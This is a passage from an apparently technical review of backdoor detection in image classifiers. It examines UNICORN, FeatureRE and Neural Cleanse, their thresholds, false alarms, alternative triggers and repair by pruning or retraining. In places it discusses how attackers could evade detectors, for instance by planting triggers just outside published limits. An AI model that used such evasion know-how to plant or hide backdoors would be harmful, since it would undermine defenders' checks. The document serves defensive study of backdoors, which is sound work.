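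The switching rule also makes mask size a poor basis for detection. Neural Cleanse keeps penalizing mask size, but this rule removes that penalty once the mask is within 10%, and the classification loss may even enlarge the mask up to that limit. The searches for "ship" and for an uninfected label could therefore both end with masks of 9.5%.

UNICORN therefore uses the success rate, classifying a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any label works on more than 90% of images. Because this threshold is fixed, having several infected labels does not make each one harder to detect, as it can in an outlier test. However, each additional label adds another chance of a false alarm. If every uninfected label had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a clean model with ten labels would be flagged about 10% of the time, and one with 200 labels about 87% of the time.

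The defender also has to estimate the success rate from few images. Wang, Mei and colleagues measured it on test images that the search had not used. To do the same, a defender with only 100 clean images would have to hold some back. With 45 held-out images, the estimate for a trigger with a true success rate of 90% would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, enough to put many borderline triggers on the wrong side of the threshold.

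### How often the reconstructed triggers work

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight kinds of planted trigger, using eight network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, for 88 combinations in all. The average success rate on unseen images was 96.37% for triggers in pixel space (the patch, blended picture and sinusoidal signal), 96.55% for colour filters, 95.55% for warping and 93.92% for colour quantization. Their overall figure of 95.60% is the average of these four numbers. Weighting the eight kinds of trigger equally gives about 96.0%.

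In five of the 88 combinations, the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than 90% of images, so the detection rule would not have flagged the target label. The lowest rate was 82.29%, for quantization on a MobileNetV2 network. Two of the other four cases involved warping, on two different networks, and the remaining two involved the blended picture and the sinusoidal signal, both on an ImageNet network.

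The researchers compared their method with earlier ones using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They included Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-Arm and a method by Hu and colleagues that searches for several different triggers for each label.

| Method | Pixel-space triggers | Colour filters | Warp | Quantization | Average over eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90.9% | 68.3% | 61.9% | 55.8% | 74.4% |
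| K-Arm | 89.7% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 74.1% |
| TABOR | 90.6% | 67.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% | 73.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 91.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| UNICORN | 99.5% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The four older methods perform almost identically, although their penalties and search strategies differ. They all use a mask and pattern over pixels, so their similar results support Wang, Mei and colleagues' view that the pixel-space formula limits them on filters, warps and quantization. UNICORN's advantage of about nine points on the three pixel-space triggers needs another explanation, since the older formula can already express those triggers.

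The constraints also work with a different objective. Wang, Mei and colleagues applied UNICORN to an encoder, which converts images into features for other classifiers and so has no labels. They replaced the classification loss with a measure of how closely the altered images' features matched those of one reference image from the target class. On classifiers built on the encoder, the reconstructed triggers worked 97.01% of the time on average, compared with 97.87% for the planted patch. For the class "airplane", the reconstructed trigger worked more often than the planted one (99.92% against 98.92%), which is possible because the search optimizes for success.

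### What happens without the disentanglement constraint

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the disentanglement constraint by removing it from the search on EfficientNetB0 models trained on CIFAR-10. They report that the average success rate fell from 94.25% to 64.56%, although their individual results without the constraint average 65.0%.

| Planted trigger | Success rate with the constraint | Success rate without it |
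|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.95% | 68.08% |
| Blended picture | 97.89% | 64.64% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 95.99% | 68.78% |
| 1977 filter | 92.42% | 63.20% |
| Kelvin filter | 95.54% | 55.42% |
| Moon filter | 91.41% | 70.50% |
| Warp | 85.93% | 58.82% |
| Quantization | 95.89% | 70.54% |

Removing a constraint leaves every previous solution available and adds new ones, so it cannot raise the lowest possible loss on the search images. The lower success rate must have another cause.

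Without the constraint, the search is likely to overfit, because P and Q are large networks and it has only about 100 images. The networks can learn to push each image towards "ship" by exploiting its particular content, and such changes may not work on new images. The mixture test makes this harder because the trigger's activations from one image must also work with the remaining activations of others. If each of the 90 images from other classes can be paired with any of the 99 remaining images, the changes must work on 8,910 combinations instead of 90 images.

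The results for Neural Cleanse fit this explanation. Its mask and pattern contain only 4,096 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, so it is less able to overfit, and adding the constraint raised its success rate on the 1977 filter by only about seven points. UNICORN gained 29 points on the same filter, though on a different network. A direct test would compare success on the images used in the search with success on new images, but Wang, Mei and colleagues report only success on new images. The search without the constraint may also have stopped at a poor solution, which would lower success on both sets.

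### Detection accuracy

Because searches on clean models can succeed too, Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested the 90% rule on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10. For each of three attacks, they compared 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones.

| Method | Patch | 1977 filter | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| TABOR | 92.5% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
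| Hu and colleagues | 92.5% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| UNICORN | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

K-Arm classified all 40 models as clean in the filter comparison, so its 50% accuracy there is no better than guessing. UNICORN found all 20 filter models but missed one patch model and two warp models. It also wrongly flagged one clean model in each comparison. Each method has the same number of false alarms in all three columns, which suggests that the comparisons may have used the same 20 clean models. One false alarm among 20 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

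Independent tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues found more false alarms. UNICORN flagged 20 of 60 clean CIFAR-10 models (6 with ResNet18, 6 with VGG16 and 8 with DenseNet121), while Neural Cleanse flagged none. UNICORN also detected 243 of 300 backdoored models, and its average accuracy over all the tests was 78.61%, compared with 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. Its advantage came entirely from the harder attacks. On models with patches or blended pictures, UNICORN detected 104 of 120 and Neural Cleanse detected 115.

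Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that the additional constraints in recent methods favour backdoors that stand out in the internal activations. In their measurements, patches stood out less than warps or quantization did. If they are right, the disentanglement constraint may help detect elaborate triggers but make simple ones harder to detect.

Xu, Huang and colleagues instead tested whether UNICORN could identify the correct target label. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models with different targets and ran UNICORN five times on each, using 2,500 clean images instead of 100. UNICORN identified the right label in all 50 trials for patches and in 86% for warps, but in only 34% for quantization. For the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for every image, it was right in 18% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels.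 On traffic signs, it was right in only 34% of trials for warped images.

The result for quantization looks very different from the 99.33% success rate in Wang, Mei and colleagues' own test. Both results are possible if searches for several labels succeed, because the trigger for the correct label can then work almost every time without standing out from the others. Differences in how the two groups trained their models may also have contributed. The 95.60% average is a poor measure of how often a defender would reach the right conclusion, even though the *TrojAI Final Report* cites it in describing UNICORN as a robust solution.

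### Running time

On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Each step runs and updates two additional networks, and the defender still has to search separately for every label. Wang, Mei and colleagues suggest reducing the running time with K-Arm's scheduling, which concentrates on the most promising labels, and with lower-precision arithmetic.

Xu, Huang and colleagues measured a larger difference in speed between UNICORN and their own method, which does not search label by label. Their method took 60 seconds on CIFAR-10 and was more than 20 times faster than UNICORN, so UNICORN took over 20 minutes to inspect one model. With 200 labels instead of ten, UNICORN would need 20 times as many searches, and larger images would make each search slower.

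## What happens when the thresholds are tightened or loosened

UNICORN has adjustable limits on reconstruction error (α), mask size (β), SSIM (γ) and the disentanglement loss (δ). To test how much the default values matter, Wang, Mei and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, changing one limit at a time. They used an EfficientNetB0 network and four planted triggers: the yellow patch, the 1977 filter, the warp and colour quantization.

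They measured trigger mismatch in the network's internal activations. If the planted trigger produces the activation vector a and the reconstructed trigger produces b, their cosine similarity is

a·b / (|a| |b|).

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees, and 0.46 to 63 degrees. Wang, Mei and colleagues do not report how similar the activations of unrelated images are, so it is unclear whether 0.46 indicates any real resemblance.

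The score also measures something different from the attack success rate. With the default settings on this network, the reconstructed quantization trigger worked on 95.89% of images and had a similarity of 0.69. The reconstructed warp trigger had a lower success rate (85.93%) but a higher similarity (0.80).

### Why a limit can fail in both directions

Each limit defines a set of permitted triggers, and the search looks for the one with the lowest loss. If the limit is too tight, it excludes the planted trigger and everything close to it, so the search returns something else. If it is too loose, it also permits other changes, and the search may return one of these because its loss is lower than the planted trigger's.

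Suppose a planted trigger needs 3% of the mask and has a loss of 0.05, while an unrelated change needs 15% and has a loss of 0.02. A 1% budget excludes both, a 10% budget admits only the planted trigger, and a 20% budget admits both. At 20%, an ideal search returns the unrelated change because its loss is lower. The lowest achievable loss never increases as the budget grows, but the result's similarity to the planted trigger rises and then falls.

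### The mask-size budget

The scores for different budgets follow this pattern:

| Planted trigger | β = 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% (default) | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1977 filter | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Warp | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Quantization | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

All four triggers do best with a 10% budget. The filter can do so even though it changes every pixel, because the budget applies to the learned representation and not to the pixels.

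Doubling the mask budget to 20% lowers the patch's score by 0.08 and the other three scores by 0.11 to 0.15. One possible reason for the larger drops is that a change to the whole image has many near-equivalents, so a larger mask gives the search more ways to move away from the planted version.

### Larger patches

Wang, Mei and colleagues repeated the budget test with larger patches.

| Planted patch | Share of image | β = 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
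|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 6×6 | 3.5% | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 9×9 | 7.9% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

A tight budget can produce a low score even when it is large enough to cover the planted trigger, so excluding the trigger is not the only reason tight budgets fail. The 3×3 patch covers 27 colour values and a 1% budget allows about 31, yet the score is only 0.46. The 9×9 patch scores almost as well with the same budget, which could cover only an eighth of it. Each patch does best with a budget at least two and a half times its own size, and the smallest patch does best with a budget 11 times its size.

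Wang, Mei and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that the learned representation spreads a compact patch over more entries than it occupies in pixel space. The 27 values would be enough only if P left that corner of the image almost unchanged.

The search may also need a larger mask-size budget than the trigger requires. Mask entries can be fractional, and the ones that matter are unknown at first. With a 1% budget, the size penalty may shrink useful entries before the search has identified them. A larger budget leaves room for the useful entries along with some unnecessary ones.

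A third possibility is that networks learn only part of a trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) gives this reason for capping reconstructed triggers at 10% of the image. Partial learning could explain why the 9×9 patch reaches 0.69 with a 5% budget, which is too small to cover it, but it cannot explain why the 3×3 patch fails at 1%, because a partly learned trigger would need an even smaller mask.

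Increasing the budget from 10% to 20% lowers the score by 0.08 for the 3×3 patch and 0.01 for the 6×6 patch, but raises it by 0.02 for the 9×9 patch. This fits the idea that unused budget lowers the score, since the smallest patch leaves the most budget unused. The gain of 0.02 may be due to chance, because Wang, Mei and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

They conclude that a budget of around 10% is robust because larger patches still score highly. But at that setting, the 9×9 patch scores 0.11 lower than the 3×3 patch. All three patches cover less than 10% of the image, so the test does not show how well the default budget works for a patch that exceeds it.

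### The SSIM bound

For SSIM, a higher threshold is stricter, so the table runs from loose to tight.

| Planted trigger | γ = 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 (default) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Warp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Quantization | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Wang, Mei and colleagues describe the similarity as stable for γ between 0.85 and 0.95, but 0.90 is the only value they tested between those endpoints. All four scores are lower at 0.95 than at 0.90, by 0.06 to 0.13, so the results do not support stability up to 0.95.

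An SSIM bound of 0.95 may exclude some planted patches. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured an average SSIM of 0.956 for a planted patch on CIFAR-10 in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. This patch probably falls below 0.95 on some images, although its settings may differ from those in UNICORN's tests.

Exclusion is a less convincing explanation for the other triggers. Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.978 for the warp, well above the bound, yet the warp's similarity score in the UNICORN test drops from 0.80 to 0.70. Quantization scored 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, with a squared error close to that of five-bit rounding.

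The round trip through P and Q may be part of the problem, because its errors lower SSIM before the search applies any trigger. Suppose each reconstructed value is off by 2.6 brightness levels, which α = 0.01 permits if it limits the mean absolute difference. In a smooth window with a variance of 0.0025, independent errors of this size lower SSIM to about 0.98. This is about a third of the permitted loss when γ is 0.95, but about a tenth when γ is 0.85.

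The filter loses most between 0.90 and 0.95, which is plausible because filters can change brightness and contrast across the whole image. If a filter darkens every pixel by the same factor, a bound of 0.95 allows it to reduce brightness by about a fifth, a bound of 0.85 by a third, and a bound of 0.65 by about half. The looser bounds therefore allow strong visible changes that may have little to do with the planted trigger.

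This test omits the blended picture, even though it is the trigger most likely to violate the default bound. Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.784 for this trigger on CIFAR-10. If UNICORN's blended picture had a similar SSIM, the default bound excluded it, yet the reconstructed trigger worked on 97.89% of images with the same network. We therefore cannot infer from a high success rate that the bound admits the planted trigger.

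### Reconstruction error and disentanglement

The limits on reconstruction error and disentanglement loss gave the following scores:

| Planted trigger | α = 0.005 | 0.01 (default) | 0.05 | 0.1 | δ = 0.5 (default) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1977 filter | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
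| Warp | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Quantization | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the scores by only 0.04 to 0.08. The SSIM bound may explain why the effect is so small. It applies to the final altered image, which includes round-trip errors, so it can rule out many of the distortions that a loose α would allow.

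The drop also hints at which norm Wang, Mei and colleagues used. If α limited the square root of the summed squared differences, even a value of 0.1 would allow an error of only about half a brightness level per colour value. That would leave almost no room for a hidden trigger, so a fall from 0.88 to 0.80 for the patch would be surprising. An average over the pixel values fits the results better, though it is not the only explanation.

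Loosening δ does much more damage. For a single image, a cross-entropy loss of L means the model gives the target label a probability of e^(−L).

| δ | Probability of the target label at the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

A model that divided its probability equally among ten labels would have a loss of about 2.3, so a limit of 5 accepts mixtures that the network almost certainly does not classify as "ship". At that limit, the constraint has lost most of its effect, and the scores are 0.16 to 0.26 lower than at the default.

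Neither test shows what happens when these limits are too tight. The smallest α tested was 0.005, which gave almost the same results as the default, and Wang, Mei and colleagues did not try a δ below 0.5.

Detection accuracy also depends on the layer at which the defender splits the network. In tests of FeatureRE on ResNet18, Wang, Mei and colleagues found that average detection accuracy was 86.5% with the split at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% with it at the last. They attribute the difference to deeper layers separating features more cleanly. A threshold chosen for one layer may therefore not suit another.

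### The number of clean images

The number of clean images also affects how well the constraints work. UNICORN's similarity score for the patch was 0.88 with either five or ten images per class. Going from five to ten raised the score from 0.66 to 0.72 for the filter, from 0.78 to 0.80 for the warp and from 0.60 to 0.69 for quantization. A fixed patch may need fewer examples because the search does not have to learn how the change depends on the image.

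With two images per class, the scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.74. Using 50 images per class instead of 10 raised no score by more than 0.01.

FeatureRE also needed about ten images per class to detect backdoors reliably. Wang, Mei and colleagues suggest that the search overfits with fewer. Removing a backdoor required fewer images. FeatureRE does this by reversing the sign of the activations under its mask, which reduced the success rate of a planted warp to 0.08% with five images per class and 0.04% with ten.

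### Missed backdoors and false alarms

UNICORN's threshold tests measure similarity but not detection. For FeatureRE, Wang, Mei and colleagues varied three limits and counted detection errors on 20 clean ResNet18 models and 20 backdoored with the input-aware attack.

τ₁ limits the squared error of the altered images, τ₂ limits how much the masked activations vary between those images, and τ₃ limits the share of activations the mask covers.

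| Limit | Value | Missed backdoors | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| | 0.15 (default) | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| | 0.35 | 0 | 3 | 93% |
| τ₂ | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 90% |
| | 0.25 (default) | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 93% |
| τ₃ | 3% | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| | 5% (default) | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| | 10% | 1 | 2 | 93% |

FeatureRE classifies a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. Looser limits allow more possible triggers, so more models exceed 80%, both clean and backdoored. This reduces missed backdoors but increases false alarms.

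Wang, Mei and colleagues call the method insensitive to these limits because accuracy stays at or above 90%. But accuracy combines missed backdoors and false alarms, which change in opposite directions, and the result depends on having equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Suppose a defender inspects 1,000 models, ten of which contain backdoors. At the rates in the table, setting τ₁ to 0.35 would find all ten but also flag about 149 clean models. The default would find nine or ten and flag about 50 clean models. A defender who can retrain every flagged model might accept the looser limit, while one who has to reject flagged models might not.

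These rates are rough estimates from 20 models of each kind. Three extra false alarms are weak evidence on their own, but the researchers never saw fewer false alarms or more missed backdoors when they loosened any of the three limits.

The test is also weak evidence about other triggers. On the normalized scale that τ₁ uses, the patch in Tajalli and colleagues' measurements has a squared error of about 0.07 and the blended picture about 0.20. A τ₁ of 0.05 would exclude both, and the default of 0.15 would exclude only the blended picture. The number of missed backdoors could therefore change quite differently for those attacks.

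Some errors are hard to remove with any threshold shared by all classes. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), detectors can miss a backdoor if the attacker poisons so little data that the trigger leaves only a weak signal. They can also raise false alarms for classes with unusually strong features. If a clean class produces a stronger signal than a weakly planted trigger, any cutoff low enough to catch the trigger will also flag the clean class.

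The best threshold may also depend on whether the defender wants to detect backdoors or repair the model. For detection, limiting FeatureRE's activation mask to 3% avoided false alarms but missed two more backdoors than the default. For repair, a mask that is too small leaves part of the backdoor in place. With a limit of 1%, a planted warp still succeeded 57.75% of the time after repair, compared with 0.04% at the default. Varying τ₁ from 0.05 to 0.35 made almost no difference to repair.

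### Choosing thresholds without knowing the trigger

A defender cannot repeat UNICORN's tests on a suspicious model, because calculating the similarity score requires the planted trigger. The defender can measure how often the reconstructed trigger works, but choosing limits to maximize this rate would favour loose ones. In the earlier example with invented losses, the defender would then prefer the unrelated change to the planted trigger.

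The published defaults are a reasonable starting point, but they may suit the tested attacks better than others. Across four limits and four triggers, UNICORN's defaults always came within 0.01 of the best similarity score. Wang, Mei and colleagues do not report choosing these defaults on a separate set of attacks. They set FeatureRE's mask limit to 5% because smaller masks had failed to remove the warp backdoor.

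The UNICORN tests also cover only one network design and one dataset of small images. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that larger models and higher-resolution datasets make detection harder, so the same thresholds may not work as well for them. It also finds that more precise reconstruction accompanies better detection and repair, which makes activation similarity a useful guide. But Wang, Mei and colleagues did not measure detection accuracy at each threshold or compare the planted and reconstructed triggers pixel by pixel.

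Changing one limit at a time also leaves combinations untested. For example, a 20% mask budget might work better with a stricter SSIM bound, which would exclude some of the additional solutions. Testing five values for each of UNICORN's four limits would require 625 combinations. At roughly 20 minutes per inspection, an estimate based on Xu, Huang and colleagues' comparison, testing one CIFAR-10 model would take more than eight days. A defender who flagged the model if any combination produced a successful trigger would also have many more chances of a false alarm.

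Defenders with enough training data could calibrate the thresholds on models they train themselves. They could measure how often each setting raises a false alarm on clean models. To estimate how often each setting misses a backdoor, they would have to plant triggers, and the results would apply only to attacks similar to the ones they chose.

An attacker can also take the defence into account. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this by training models so that the trigger's activations were harder to separate from ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% for an ordinary patch attack to 65%, but the models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%, and the planted trigger's success rate fell from 99.98% to 93.67%. An attacker might lose less accuracy and success by planting a trigger just outside a published limit on mask size or SSIM, but neither set of threshold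 tests includes such an attack.

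## Why a working reconstruction may not be the planted trigger

UNICORN's reconstructed triggers did not match the planted ones, even with the best threshold settings. A constraint can only rule out candidates, and a backdoored network usually responds to many triggers that satisfy the same constraints. Wang, Mei and colleagues assume that the planted trigger moves the network's internal activations to a particular value along one direction. Any other input change that moves them to the same value would have the same effect, so the disentanglement constraint cannot rule it out.

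### How training creates extra triggers

The training data for the yellow-patch model contain images with the exact patch, labelled "ship", and images without it. The data don't specify how to label an image with an orange patch, or with a yellow patch missing two pixels. The network's decision boundary has to fall somewhere between the exact patch and no patch.

Suppose the network computes red plus green minus blue for each of the nine corner pixels, with each colour value between 0 and 1. It averages the results and predicts "ship" if the average exceeds 1.5. The yellow patch scores 2. An orange patch with a green value of 0.65 scores 1.65, and a yellow patch with two mid-grey pixels scores about 1.67. All three activate the backdoor, although the attacker planted only one.

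In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted 3×3 triggers in CIFAR-10 models and repeated the search from random starting points, with the size fixed at 3×3. The reconstructed triggers formed a continuous set in the space of 27 colour values, and many had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger. When the planted trigger was a checkerboard, the set included that checkerboard, its black-and-white inverse, and patterns in between. Minimizing the classification loss therefore need not lead to the planted trigger, and even a defender who knows its exact size cannot determine its colours this way.

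People other than the defender can also find such triggers. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found that someone with access to the classifier could obtain several effective alternative triggers without knowing the original or seeing the training data.

### The geometric argument

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* offers a general explanation. It divides the classifier into a feature extractor and a final layer that turns features into label scores. In ResNet18, the extractor reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. Let d_x be the change in the features when the planted trigger is added to image x, and let d be the direction of the average change, scaled to length 1. If w contains the final layer's weights for "ship", the trigger changes the score for "ship" by

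w · d_x = v(d · d_x) + r,

where v = w · d, and r comes from the part of w that is perpendicular to d. The researchers expect r to be small because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The effect then depends mainly on one number, the distance that the features move along d. Any input change that moves them equally far should raise the score by a similar amount, whatever it looks like.

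Many input changes can have the same effect as the planted trigger because the extractor reduces 3,072 input values to only 512 features. Around any image, small changes along at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions leave all the features the same, to a first approximation. The planted trigger can vary along these directions without losing its effect.

In a model with a patch backdoor, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d by increasing fractions of the shift that the planted trigger causes. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to almost 100% at the full shift. The planted trigger thus pushes the features further than necessary, so a weaker trigger could also work.

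### The robustness assumption and its limits

The argument also assumes that the planted trigger is robust, meaning that nearly all random changes to a triggered image smaller than some limit ε leave the prediction at the target label. Attackers usually want this so that the trigger survives JPEG compression or resizing. If the same ε holds for every image, a typical random change of this size keeps the target label on most triggered images at once. Adding that change to the planted trigger gives a new trigger that also works, so many working triggers lie close to the original.

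However, robustness alone guarantees only that near-copies of the planted trigger also work. A yellow patch with slight noise has different pixel values from the planted trigger, but most defenders would be happy to recover it. The paper leaves both ε and the distance measure open, so the robustness assumption does not imply that visually different triggers exist. That conclusion depends on the argument about features, which relies on expected sizes and typical behaviour. The abstract describes the existence of alternative triggers as proved, but the paper states no theorem.

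The assumption can also be false. Hwang and Seok describe recent attacks that resist reconstruction, some by making patterns close to the planted trigger less likely to work.

The paper is also inconsistent about the backdoor region, which it first describes as part of the feature space that the model labels as "ship" and later defines as all of that space. Under the later definition, a clean model has such a region too, and every successful adversarial example reaches it.

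### Other patterns after the planted trigger stops working

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests whether other patterns still work after a defender has neutralized the planted trigger. The researchers repaired backdoored ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10 with two methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, to suppress those that push predictions towards the target label. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains it to match the internal attention maps of a clean network. The table gives the share of images that each repaired model assigned to the target label.

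| Planted trigger | Planted, after BAN | Other patterns, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Other patterns, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten labels, random guessing would produce the target label 10% of the time. Almost all these repairs succeeded by the usual measure, yet other patterns still produced the target label for most images. A low success rate for the planted trigger therefore does not show that a model is safe from deliberate misclassification.

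It is less clear that these patterns use what remains of the backdoor. Each was made for a single image, whereas a reconstructed trigger has to work on many. In that respect, the patterns resemble adversarial examples, which also exist in clean models. Before repair, ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target label succeeded on 98.18% of images in the patch model, even with no colour value changed by more than 8 levels. The researchers checked that the planted triggers had no effect on clean models, but they did not report how often the single-image patterns succeed on clean models. If that rate were also around 80%, the results after repair would be weak evidence that the patterns use the backdoor.

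The researchers also retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled images that carried the other patterns. For the patch, blended-picture and warp backdoors, those patterns still worked on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images afterward. Retraining on one fixed reconstructed trigger had been far more effective in the Neural Cleanse experiments, so patterns made for individual images are a poor substitute for a universal trigger for retraining.

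It is also uncertain whether a search like UNICORN's could return these patterns. Their reported SSIM on CIFAR-10 is between 0.19 and 0.25, far below the bound of 0.85, but these scores are puzzling. By the SSIM formula, independent noise of 8 levels would lower SSIM only to about 0.48, even in a flat window. The reported scores also barely fall when the permitted change rises from 8 to 32 levels, so something other than the size of the change may be lowering them.

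### Neurons shared by the two triggers

Neural Cleanse provided earlier evidence from triggers that work on many images. Wang, Yao and colleagues identified the most important 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer for the planted trigger and for the reconstructed one. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set, so identical sets score 1. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their neurons, the score is s / (2 − s). The third column gives the approximate value of s calculated from each score. The last column compares how strongly the two triggers activated the planted trigger's neurons.

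| Model | Overlap score | Approximate share of neurons in common | Average activation, reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.807 | 89% | 89% |
| GTSRB | 0.892 | 94% | 89% |
| YouTube Face | 0.583 | 74% | 86% |
| PubFig | 0.775 | 87% | 74% |
| Trojan Square | 0.104 | 19% | 47% |
| Trojan Watermark | 0.117 | 21% | 50% |

In the first four models, which carry BadNets backdoors, the reconstructed and planted triggers mostly activated the same neurons. In PubFig, the reconstructed mask was only 30% the size of the planted one, yet the two sets of activated neurons shared about 87% of their members. A trigger can therefore lose most of its area and still activate much the same part of the network.

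In the two Trojan Attack models, by contrast, the reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but shared only about a fifth of their most important neurons with the planted ones. That is still far more than the roughly 1% that two random sets of this size would share. The exact scores for the smaller models deserve less weight, because 1% of the 512 neurons in the MNIST model's layer is only about five.

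The difference mattered when the researchers tried to repair models by pruning. They ranked neurons by how much more strongly each responded to images with the reconstructed trigger than to clean ones, then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero. In the GTSRB model, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced both triggers' success rates to almost zero and lowered accuracy on clean images by about five percentage points. In Trojan Square, the same pruning reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%.

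A defender can test only with the reconstructed trigger, and pruning stops when the model no longer responds to that trigger. In Trojan Square, the repair would appear nearly successful in this test, but the attacker's planted trigger would still work on most images.

### Whether repair needs an exact match

Retraining worked much better than pruning on the Trojan models. Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained the models on correctly labelled images containing the reconstructed trigger. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.7% in Trojan Square and from 97.6% to zero in Trojan Watermark. A reconstructed trigger therefore appears to be good enough for repair even when it is very different from the planted one.

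The results of retraining on clean images alone weaken that conclusion. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 10.91% in Trojan Square and to zero in Trojan Watermark, so the reconstructed triggers contributed little. In the four BadNets models, the rate stayed above 93% after retraining on clean images alone but fell below 7% after retraining with the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger clearly caused the drop in those models, but there it also resembled the planted one.

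Other research supports the view that a reconstruction need not match the planted trigger exactly. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses reconstructed triggers to make a model forget its backdoor and reports that this lowered the success rates of three attacks by 99% on average across four datasets.

Qiao and colleagues found that retraining a model on a single reconstructed trigger did not reliably remove the backdoor. They tested all 51 distinct black-and-white 3×3 patterns, counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions as the same pattern. Before retraining, the planted triggers succeeded 92.3% to 99.8% of the time. Afterward, their success rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the planted pattern and the random start of the search.

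Their own method trains a generator to produce the whole range of working triggers, then retrains the model on samples from it. This reduced the planted triggers' success rates to between 1.2% and 5.9%, close to the average of 2.4% from retraining on the planted trigger itself. The defender does not need to know which sample is closest to the planted trigger, as long as the samples cover it. However, the method assumes the defender knows the trigger's size, and these experiments used 8,000 clean images, 80 times as many as UNICORN.

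A model can also have a low attack success rate while still being backdoored. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that plain gradient ascent, a common way to make a model forget a backdoor, can move the trigger's effect to other classes instead of removing it. The attack success rate counts only predictions of the original target label. If the model classified images with the yellow patch as "truck" instead of "ship", the rate would fall to zero even though the patch still controlled the prediction.

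### The case for precision

*Isolate Trigger* bases the opposing case on two measures. One is the average pixel difference between the planted and reconstructed triggers, where 0 means an exact match. The other, the functional integrity rate, is the share of images that the model misclassifies when they carry the reconstructed trigger. The paper reports the following results for its own method.

| Dataset and planted trigger | Detection accuracy | Average pixel difference | Functional integrity rate | Planted success after repair |
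|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two patches | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.99 | 0.04% |
| MNIST, one patch | 0.99 | 0.0052 | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| GTSRB, patch | 0.98 | 0.0224 | 0.94 | 0.13% |
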